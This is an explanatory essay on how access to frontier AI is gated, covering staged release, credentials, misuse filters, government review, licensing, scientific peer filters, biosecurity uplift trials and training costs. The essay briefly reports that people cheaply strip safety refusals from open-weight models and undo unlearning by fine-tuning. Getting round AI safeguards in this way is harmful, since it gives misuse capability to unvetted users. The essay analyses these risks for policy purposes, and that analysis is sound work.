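# Who may build and use frontier AI: staged release, credentials and licences

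## What can be gated, and at which point

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build them, and most people use them through those companies' websites or programming interfaces. Barriers limit who can help build these models, who can use them, and for what. Some arose without any law, such as the years of study a scientist needs, fellow researchers' decisions about whom to hire and what to publish, and the high cost of producing a large model. Companies and governments created others deliberately. A developer may release a model to a few partners first, ask users to prove who they are, or block certain requests. A government may examine a model before its public release, or forbid an activity to anyone without a permit.

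To distinguish these barriers, suppose a laboratory builds a model called Lantern that finds security flaws in a program's code faster than skilled people can.

### From research idea to user

Lantern begins with capability research, which aims to make models more capable rather than safer. A person doing this work needs researcher training, meaning years of study and supervised practice, and must pass peer filters, the decisions on admission, hiring, funding and review by which fellow researchers determine who can do research and whose work counts. A laboratory can also restrict access to a technique by keeping it secret, and a government could restrict its publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses classifying research on the ground that research itself, not just product development, can lead to dangerous AI.

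The second point is the training run, the computation that produces the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. Post-training then refines it with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. The result is a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training is already limited to those with the chips and the money (a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop), and a law could also require permission.

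"Training cost" can therefore mean either the years a researcher spends in training, along with their supervisors' time, or the price of a model's training run. The two can change independently, since cheaper chips make a training run less expensive but do not shorten a doctorate.

Developers often use a finished model internally before anyone outside can use it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used several recent models this way before releasing them. Some models are never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Lantern's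 developers might spend months using it on their own software.

Access can also be cut off at this point, for some or all staff. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank.

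Developers release models to outsiders in two main ways. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests to it, so the developer can log or limit their use, or withdraw access. Under open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe finer steps between fully closed and fully open. A developer may offer only an app, an interface to which other programs can send requests, or a service for fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. Some developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, but most models that people loosely call "open source" come with the weights alone.

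The last point at which a laboratory can restrict access is the individual function. For example, it can let everyone use Lantern to explain a program or tidy its code, but withhold the model's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that hosts a model keeps considerable control over it after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off an account, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Anthropic used this control in June 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users. It later restored both models.

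Nobody could have done that with published weights. A download is a complete copy, and the host loses all its powers over that copy. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can take the file down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real obstacle to casual misuse. But copies on private disks and other sites remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. If Lantern's makers found a fault a month after publishing the model, they could post a corrected version, but users could ignore it.

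A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals with further training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Some developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but Tse and colleagues report that others have defeated the best of these methods by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. The largest models are harder to alter and run, which favours well-funded groups, but once one such group has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, people with no special skill can download it. The developer's safety tests then cover only the original model, and nobody has tested the altered versions in circulation.

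Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing harmful material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. A user can still supply the missing information in a request. The method would also be difficult to apply to Lantern, because the model needs most of the dangerous knowledge for its proper job.

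### One skill, two uses

A bank's security team could use Lantern to find and repair flaws in the bank's software, while a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. A capability that can serve both protective and harmful ends is called dual-use. The two users might send identical requests, since both need to know where the flaws are.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the situation as a game with three players. The laboratory moves first by committing to a release policy. A defender and an attacker then compete over a series of moves, each with the access that policy allows. Giving Lantern to defenders a month early, for example, would let them repair some flaws before attackers had the same tool.

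No one can tell the bank from the criminal by inspecting Lantern alone. Each deliberate gate therefore depends on the request, the date, the user, the model's measured abilities, or the conduct of the firm that built it.

### Five gates

For any system of tiers, RUSI asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse is open to those denied access. The gates differ on these points and in how long a decision lasts.

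A misuse filter is a safeguard that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. It automatically checks each message against rules written by the developer. A filter on Lantern, for example, would block a request for a working attack whether it came from the bank or the criminal. In a peer filter, by contrast, researchers use their own discretion to judge an applicant or a paper, each decision covers one post, grant or publication, and those refused can usually apply elsewhere. In Fable 5, as Anthropic describes it, separate AI systems check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (the use of one model's answers to train another). When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that its deliberately cautious settings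 would catch some harmless requests. Users have at best an informal way to challenge a block. OpenAI, for instance, invites users of its cybersecurity programme to contact support if a filter blocks clearly defensive work.

Staged release means releasing a model to successively wider groups, or in successively stronger versions. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026. The developer decides when to open each stage, usually based on its own tests. People outside the current group can ask to join or wait. The first users are often trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before the public can. A staged release can end in open weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and finally for download. Lantern might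 go to the maintainers of widely used operating systems in its first month and to everyone in its sixth.

Credentialed access depends on the user's verified identity, employer, profession or purpose. Waiting does not help a person who lacks the credential. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the misuse filters lifted for vetted partners, so the functions a user gets depend on their credential. Anthropic kept this split for the next versions in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

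The developer again decides who gets access. Organisations that apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity users, must identify themselves and explain their professional use, according to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approval lasts only while the user meets the conditions, and someone who loses it over account security must verify again and reapply. Some rejected applicants can try again, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Some filters still apply to approved users. Under similar rules for Lantern, the bank's engineer could get access by showing an employer and a purpose, but an amateur with equally good intentions might not.

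Downloading a model's weights can also require a credential. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests giving the weights of some frontier models only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank gives health data only to approved users. The researchers would then have to keep their copies from leaking.

In pre-release review, a government or outside body examines a finished model before its public release. The American version is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to determine which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The scheme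 is voluntary. The order includes no power to refuse a release, and it gives developers no right they could enforce in court. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Lantern would be an obvious candidate for the test. Its makers could give the government access for a month and still release the model if the reviewers disliked what they found, unless some other law prevented it.

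A licence is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden, and the authorities can refuse or revoke it. In American law, the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines the term broadly to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or other form of permission. The agency decides whether to grant a licence, using criteria that should appear in a statute or regulation. A licence may run for a fixed term, but under the federal code, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely renewal application. A refused applicant can generally ask a court to review the decision.

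*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A development licence could require Lantern's makers to protect the weights from theft and to assess the risks before training began. If only deployment required a licence, they could still build the model and use it themselves without one. Either rule would affect some incumbents and some firms hoping to enter the market.

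Review and licensing are easy to confuse. The legal difference is whether a developer that declines to take part, or whose model does badly, may still go ahead. The June order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Each gate works at only some of the points on Lantern's path. If the laboratory published the weights, it would lose control of the last two points in the table.

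| Point where access can close | Barriers that can stand there | Effect on Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the methods | Researcher training, peer filters, secrecy, limits on publication | Outsiders cannot learn how to build a model like it |
| Running the training | The model's training cost, a development licence | The laboratory cannot start the run |
| Using the model inside the laboratory | The laboratory's own rules, conditions in a development licence, a government order | Some or all staff cannot use it |
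| Using the model outside | Staged release, credentialed access, pre-release review, a deployment licence | Users wait, qualify or go without |
| Using particular functions | Misuse filters, and credentials that lift them | Users can have code explained but cannot obtain a working attack |

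## Do training and peer judgement already regulate science?

Researcher training and peer filters existed long before anyone proposed rules for AI, and nobody designed them as safeguards. They still carry much of the weight in arguments about whether AI needs gates of its own. The argument from existing filters has four premises:

1. Advanced research, including the dangerous kind, takes years of training.
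2. That training passes through peers, who admit students, supervise them, hire them, fund them and review their work.
3. Societies have therefore long regulated inquiry without requiring a licence for it.
4. AI now supplies expertise to people who never served the apprenticeship.

Some people argue that requiring credentials to use a model merely restores the old filter. A virologist once needed years of study and repeated favourable judgements to learn how to handle a dangerous virus, so outsiders lose nothing they used to have if they must prove their standing before a model teaches them the same thing. Others argue that the existing filters are enough. In their view, the skill that matters still comes from long practice under supervision, whatever a model can explain, and a credential check would burden honest users for little gain.

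Most of the evidence comes from biology. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say that language models can help users do without know-how that once took decades to acquire, and they rank this as the most immediate misuse risk. Montague (2023) opposes access controls on large numbers of people in biotechnology and prefers gathering intelligence to detect the large footprint that a serious weapons programme leaves.

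### What peers judge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of science as a self-governing community in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared that community to a political body, and its workings to those of a market. Scientists choose their own problems in light of what others have just found, much as producers respond to prices, and no central office directs them. Discipline comes from scientific opinion. No one is competent to judge all of science, but each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping areas of competence keep standards roughly even across science.

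Peers in this account ask whether work is plausible, important and original, not whether it is dangerous. Fehér describes Polanyi's pure science as the pursuit of truth for its own sake, unconcerned with moral, political or economic consequences. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) takes his warnings about economic influence on science seriously but calls for a more moderate version of his main conclusions. Practice seems to match the theory on what peers look for. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the US Congress that most scientists are seldom if ever encouraged to consider misuse. His testimony, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), also criticised federal rules that leave funding agencies and the scientists they fund to review security questions themselves.

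Peers do control entry to research, but they select for merit, so any protection this has given the public is a by-product.

### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explains how that by-product could arise. He observes that large-scale destruction requires both the ability and the wish to cause it. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Such people rarely want to kill at random, and the disturbed loner who does usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the skills of a trained virologist.

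Esvelt has twice estimated how many people already have the ability. The 2021 testimony starts with the two million or more people worldwide who had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or an equivalent degree over thirty years. Esvelt assumed that one in twenty had some training in growing mammalian cells, and that one in twenty of those had enough practice to follow a published protocol for assembling a virus, which gives 5,000 people. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) started with virologists instead. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in twenty years, and at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring disciplines also worked with viruses, which makes 10,000. The United States trains about a third of such scientists, so the world total is perhaps 30,000.

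The two figures differ sixfold only because their assumptions differ, and neither is based on a test of what these people can do. Both leave out technicians and students, who, according to the testimony, might be about as numerous. But even the higher estimate is a tiny fraction of the number of people who use AI.

If *N* people are able to carry out an attack and a share *m* of them would want to, the expected number of attackers is *N* × *m*. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is one in a million. The expected number is then 0.03 among 30,000 trained people and 30 among 30 million people with a sufficiently helpful model. If Amodei is right that the motive is rarer among trained people, the difference is larger, because widening the group would raise the average *m* as well as *N*.

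But nobody knows *m*. In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt could name only one person in history who had the training and would definitely have released a pandemic virus given the knowledge: Seiichi Endo, of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. One case is too few to support a rate. Amodei concedes that the best objection to his argument concerns motive. A biological attack might infect the attacker, it doesn't suit the fantasies of most violent people, and it may take months of careful work that a disturbed person lacks the patience for. He would bet against attacks following as soon as they become widely possible. He worries about the risk from millions of people over several years, and from determined terrorists, who do have the patience.

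The ability to use new techniques also spreads without help from AI. Esvelt reports that a typical advance in biotechnology has taken one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students. The need for years of training is therefore a strong barrier to using the newest techniques, but becomes much weaker once they are about a decade old.

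### Can a model replace the apprenticeship?

The answer depends partly on how much of an apprenticeship is tacit knowledge, or skill people cannot fully put into words. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that threat assessments have underrated tacit knowledge since the 1980s, each time a new technology seemed to put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years, and the result still differed from the original.

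Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have habits of hand and eye that they may not notice. Teams know things together that no member knows alone, and much of this knowledge disappears when they disband. Organisations have ways of working that help or hinder learning. Written instructions convey little of this, whether a person or a model writes them, and a novice cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* similarly argues that skill in handling pathogens is a greater barrier than getting hold of them.

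Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a protocol in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm do not require it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), of the US research institute RAND, go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding that models can already guide a motivated user. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus, but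 their evidence consists of dialogues, which do not show that a novice could carry out the instructions.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Esvelt disagree largely because they have different dangerous acts in mind. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the staff at Stepnogorsk had to make it in bulk, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts processing, scale-up and dissemination among the obstacles. Esvelt has in mind one person with a small quantity of a virus that spreads by itself, who could skip most of those stages. The Soviet record does not fully support either view, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that a second plant had the same trouble with smallpox, which is contagious.

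Randomised trials test the question more directly by giving some novices AI and others only the internet. The first trials concerned written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most, and not by a statistically significant amount. It also cites a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

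With newer models, results on computer-based work look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had been scored on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices limited their performance.

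By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores carry over to practical laboratory work. Their trial, the largest of its kind, ran between June and August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

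Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also got further through tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance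 to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 pointed to AI "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial cannot rule out a doubling, but a tripling falls outside its interval. However, the trial and Anthropic's measurements may not have covered the same work.

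*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and notebooks for one task, DNA assembly, and traces much of the failure to bad advice from the models. The original coding showed that 56 participants in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate is 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among all 56. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

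This does not show that a repeat of the trial would find a large effect. The 29 may have been the abler participants, and the finding about 2026 models concerns the quality of their advice, not how novices perform in a laboratory. But the trial is no longer good evidence that the need for manual skill will keep stopping novices. Automation could also weaken that barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, so it has not shown that novices can do dangerous work. But the person making the request needs less skill than before.

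Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not lead to a proportional increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The claim that AI supplies expertise without an apprenticeship is currently well supported for work on a computer but unproven for work with living material. AI capability research consists almost entirely of mathematics, code and experiments on chips, so the need for an apprenticeship, which may still limit who can do virology, does little to limit who can do this research.

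### Outsiders, insiders and shared blind spots

Even before AI, there were exceptions to this argument, most commonly self-taught outsiders. Jia and colleagues point to amateurs who work in community laboratories and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Nearly all of them are harmless. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who was not a chemist but carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. All of these people repeated work that others had already described rather than advancing a field, and a determined person could do that without years of training or the approval of peers.

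Fully trained insiders are a harder case for the argument. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. Amodei writes that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks. If so, the attacker had passed every test the argument relies on, with a doctorate, a post and years of work observed by colleagues. His position also gave him the material and the skill. Endo also had graduate training, in virology. He joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, began its biological weapons programme in 1990 and remained active until his arrest in 1995.

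Amodei treats such people as rare exceptions, and their rarity supports his view that few people have both the ability and the motive. But they also count against the idea that a credential would restore a working safeguard, since Ivins would have qualified for one. Peers judged his competence at a few points in his career, and his competence was never the problem. A credential for hosted access has one advantage over peer judgement, because the host can still cut off a user it has approved. How well companies use that power depends on their vetting programmes.

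A third difficulty is that a whole field can overlook the same danger. Esvelt's example is a government-backed effort to prevent natural outbreaks by finding animal viruses capable of causing pandemics, publishing their genomes and ranking them by threat. He argues that thousands of people could also use such a list to learn which viruses to make, and that the agency, its scientists and even national security experts missed this for more than a dozen years. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) makes a similar complaint about the published synthesis of horsepox, a virus related to smallpox. He accepts that the experiment was physically harmless and that its benefits may have justified it, but objects to publicising a method that others could apply to more dangerous relatives.

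Esvelt is a party to this dispute, and many of the scientists involved believed their work would save lives. Peers can also weigh harm when they choose to, as biologists did when they paused their own work on recombinant DNA before the 1975 Asilomar conference. But adding reviewers from the same field helps little when they have all learned to ask the same questions. AI research has the same problem, because most of the people best able to judge a new training method want it to work.

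### A filter is not a licence

Training and peer judgement regulate science only in a loose sense because, unlike licensing laws, they forbid nothing. A student rejected by every university can still study at home, and an author rejected by every journal can still post the paper online. Peers can, however, withhold a salary, a laboratory, colleagues and an audience. How much this prevents depends on whether a person can work without them. Exclusion comes close to a ban in experimental virology, but a mathematician needs little more than time. Building a frontier model requires an enormous amount of computing power, but not a professor's approval.

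Research in the most dangerous fields has sometimes required licences. Esvelt notes that nuclear physics has worked under security restrictions for decades without harm to the field. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who opposes rushing to regulate AI, relies on export controls and would add on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Her position is better described as confidence in legal controls on materials and equipment than in peer judgement.

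These differences undercut the claim that a credential merely restores an earlier check. Peer judgement determined who became a researcher, but any amateur could still read a virology textbook in a library. A credential that controls what a model will explain therefore adds a new check, even if readers once had to work harder for the answer. It also concentrates the decision in the three or four companies that control access to the strongest models, and they may well adopt similar criteria. A scientist rejected by one department can apply to another, and Polanyi valued this dispersal because it kept any single authority from closing off a line of inquiry.

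The opposite conclusion, that existing filters are enough, is no better as a general rule, because it rests on the difficulty of bench work. It barely applies to finding software flaws, designing molecules on a computer or improving AI itself. The history supports a more modest claim, that the difficulty of acquiring skill has unintentionally kept dangerous abilities rare. Where AI removes that difficulty, precedent does not settle whether a deliberate restriction on access should replace it. That depends on how much the model adds, how bad the harm could be and how much the restriction would burden everyone else.

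### A peer filter under strain

Theoretical computer science shows how peer judgement changes when AI does supply the expertise. The field needs no laboratory, and its researchers compete for places at a few conferences. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the most prestigious. Its 99-member committee rewrote the rules for the 2027 meeting after what it calls intense debates.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the area or why anyone cares about them. The committee expected this to cause trouble in three ways. There would be too many papers to discuss properly. More of them would be mediocre, because newcomers who did not know the field's standards would submit the kind of weak work that insiders usually hold back. And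 some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, which defeats much of the purpose of a meeting.

Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Submissions are now public and carry the authors' names, whereas reviewers previously judged them anonymously. The STOC call for papers requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

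Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding and that an AI-generated presenter is not acceptable. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

STOC's 2025 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800 submissions. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Submissions therefore doubled even with the limit in place, but nobody can tell from the total how many papers the limit kept out or how many of the rest came mainly from AI. Submissions also rose at two other theory conferences, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS. At ICLR, a leading machine learning conference and so part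 of the peer filter for AI research itself, they rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

Under the new rules, the committee judges the author as well as the paper. A correct proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject. The committee no longer trusts that inference, so it asks to see the author explain the work. This resembles an oral examination more than a licence. Someone who found an important theorem with a model and cannot explain it may lose a place on the programme, but the theorem is already public and anyone may build on it. Unknown authors may be at a disadvantage, since reviewers who can see names may rely on reputation when they have twice as many papers to read.

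The committee wants to protect its members' time, the quality of the programme and the value of the talks. It does not mention danger, and a clearly presented paper on how to break a widely used cipher would meet every new requirement. The field's other main general conference, FOCS, is still deciding what to do. After a discussion at the FOCS meeting on 9 November 2026, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asked researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority. Selecting the best papers was one of several options. The survey closes on 4 January 2027.

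## The cost of training a model as a barrier, and how fast it falls

The price of a training run limits who can do frontier AI research, even without any law or committee. Frontier runs keep getting more expensive, but the price of matching an existing capability falls quickly.

### What a leading model costs

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the run cost $490 million. Epoch started from xAI's disclosures about the previous model, Grok 3, assumed how much the company had scaled up, and calculated that the run took 246 million hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that rents for about $2 an hour. A second method, which added the wear on purchased chips to the price of electricity, gave the same total. Both methods rely on vague statements by xAI, so the true cost could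 be quite different.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions now, with roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023. Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. In their breakdown, as Epoch AI summarises it, hardware made up 47–67% of a model's development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. Some leading models have cost far less than the largest runs. Anthropic's statements, collected by Epoch AI, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars each.

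The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Before it, developers run smaller trials, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. At those ratios, a company whose final runs cost $10 million would spend between $44 million and $104 million in total on computing for research and development.

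Budgets have since grown again. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total covers more than training, but it indicates how much a new competitor would have to spend, even before the cost of complying with regulations.

Universities cannot match such spending. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reports that industry-only teams have dominated the training of large models since 2017, with a share of around 81% in 2022. Even a project run on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, used less than 1% of the computing power that trained industry's largest model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to funding and suggests it may be narrower in China, where government-sponsored laboratories supply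 money and chips for large models. The shift towards industry began before 2017. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) traces a steady rise in companies' share of deep learning papers at ten leading conferences, and the rise steepened after 2012.

Ownership of the hardware has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A university can rent some of it, but can't afford enough to test a new idea on a frontier-sized model.

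### Why the barrier leaks

Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Both lower the price of reaching a fixed level of capability. Suppose that price is *C* today and falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it is *C*/*r*^*t*. A smaller actor with a budget *B* can afford it once the price has fallen to *B*, which happens after

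*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

For example, an actor with $10 million who wants a capability that costs $1 billion today has to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold each year (*r* = 3) and 2 years if it falls tenfold (*r* = 10). Raising the budget to $100 million only halves the wait, to 2.1 years at the slower rate.

The value of *r* is hard to estimate. Epoch AI tracks its two components, algorithmic progress and the price-performance of hardware, as separate trends. The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level, but this does not measure the fall in the cost of training.

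Recent models allow a rough check of the formula. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Grok 4 scored 147. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 less than seven months later. Epoch's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about 1% as much computation to train as Grok 4, though Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative. At the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, Kimi K2.5's training computation would cost roughly $7 million to $33 million. With *C* at $490 million and *B* at $10 million, the formula predicts a longer wait of 3.5 years if *r* is 3 and 1.7 years if *r* is 10.

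Taken literally, the comparison implies an *r* above 100, but technology in general did not improve that fast. Grok 4 probably used more computation than it needed to reach its score. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B came within two points of that score in the same month, also with about 1% of the computation, and the margins of error on all these scores overlap. A follower can also learn from the leader instead of waiting for methods to improve. Rates like 3 or 10 are therefore more plausible for someone working alone.

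*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. An access effect lets more actors reach a given capability, but a performance effect gives every actor more for the same money. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect and tend to reach new capabilities first. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern in the market, where the best closed models keep making new tasks possible and open models remain in "perpetual catch-up".

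If the price of a frontier run rises by a factor of *g* each year while a follower's budget stays fixed, the formula implies that the follower's delay grows by ln(*g*)/ln(*r*) years per year. With *g* at 2 and *r* at 3, the delay grows by about seven and a half months each year, even though the follower keeps gaining abilities.

How much a better model elsewhere reduces the risk depends on the danger. A bank worried about automated break-ins needs to know when criminals will get a model capable of them, and a better model elsewhere does not delay that date. The better model helps only if the bank can use it to strengthen its defences first.

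### Copying the leader's answers

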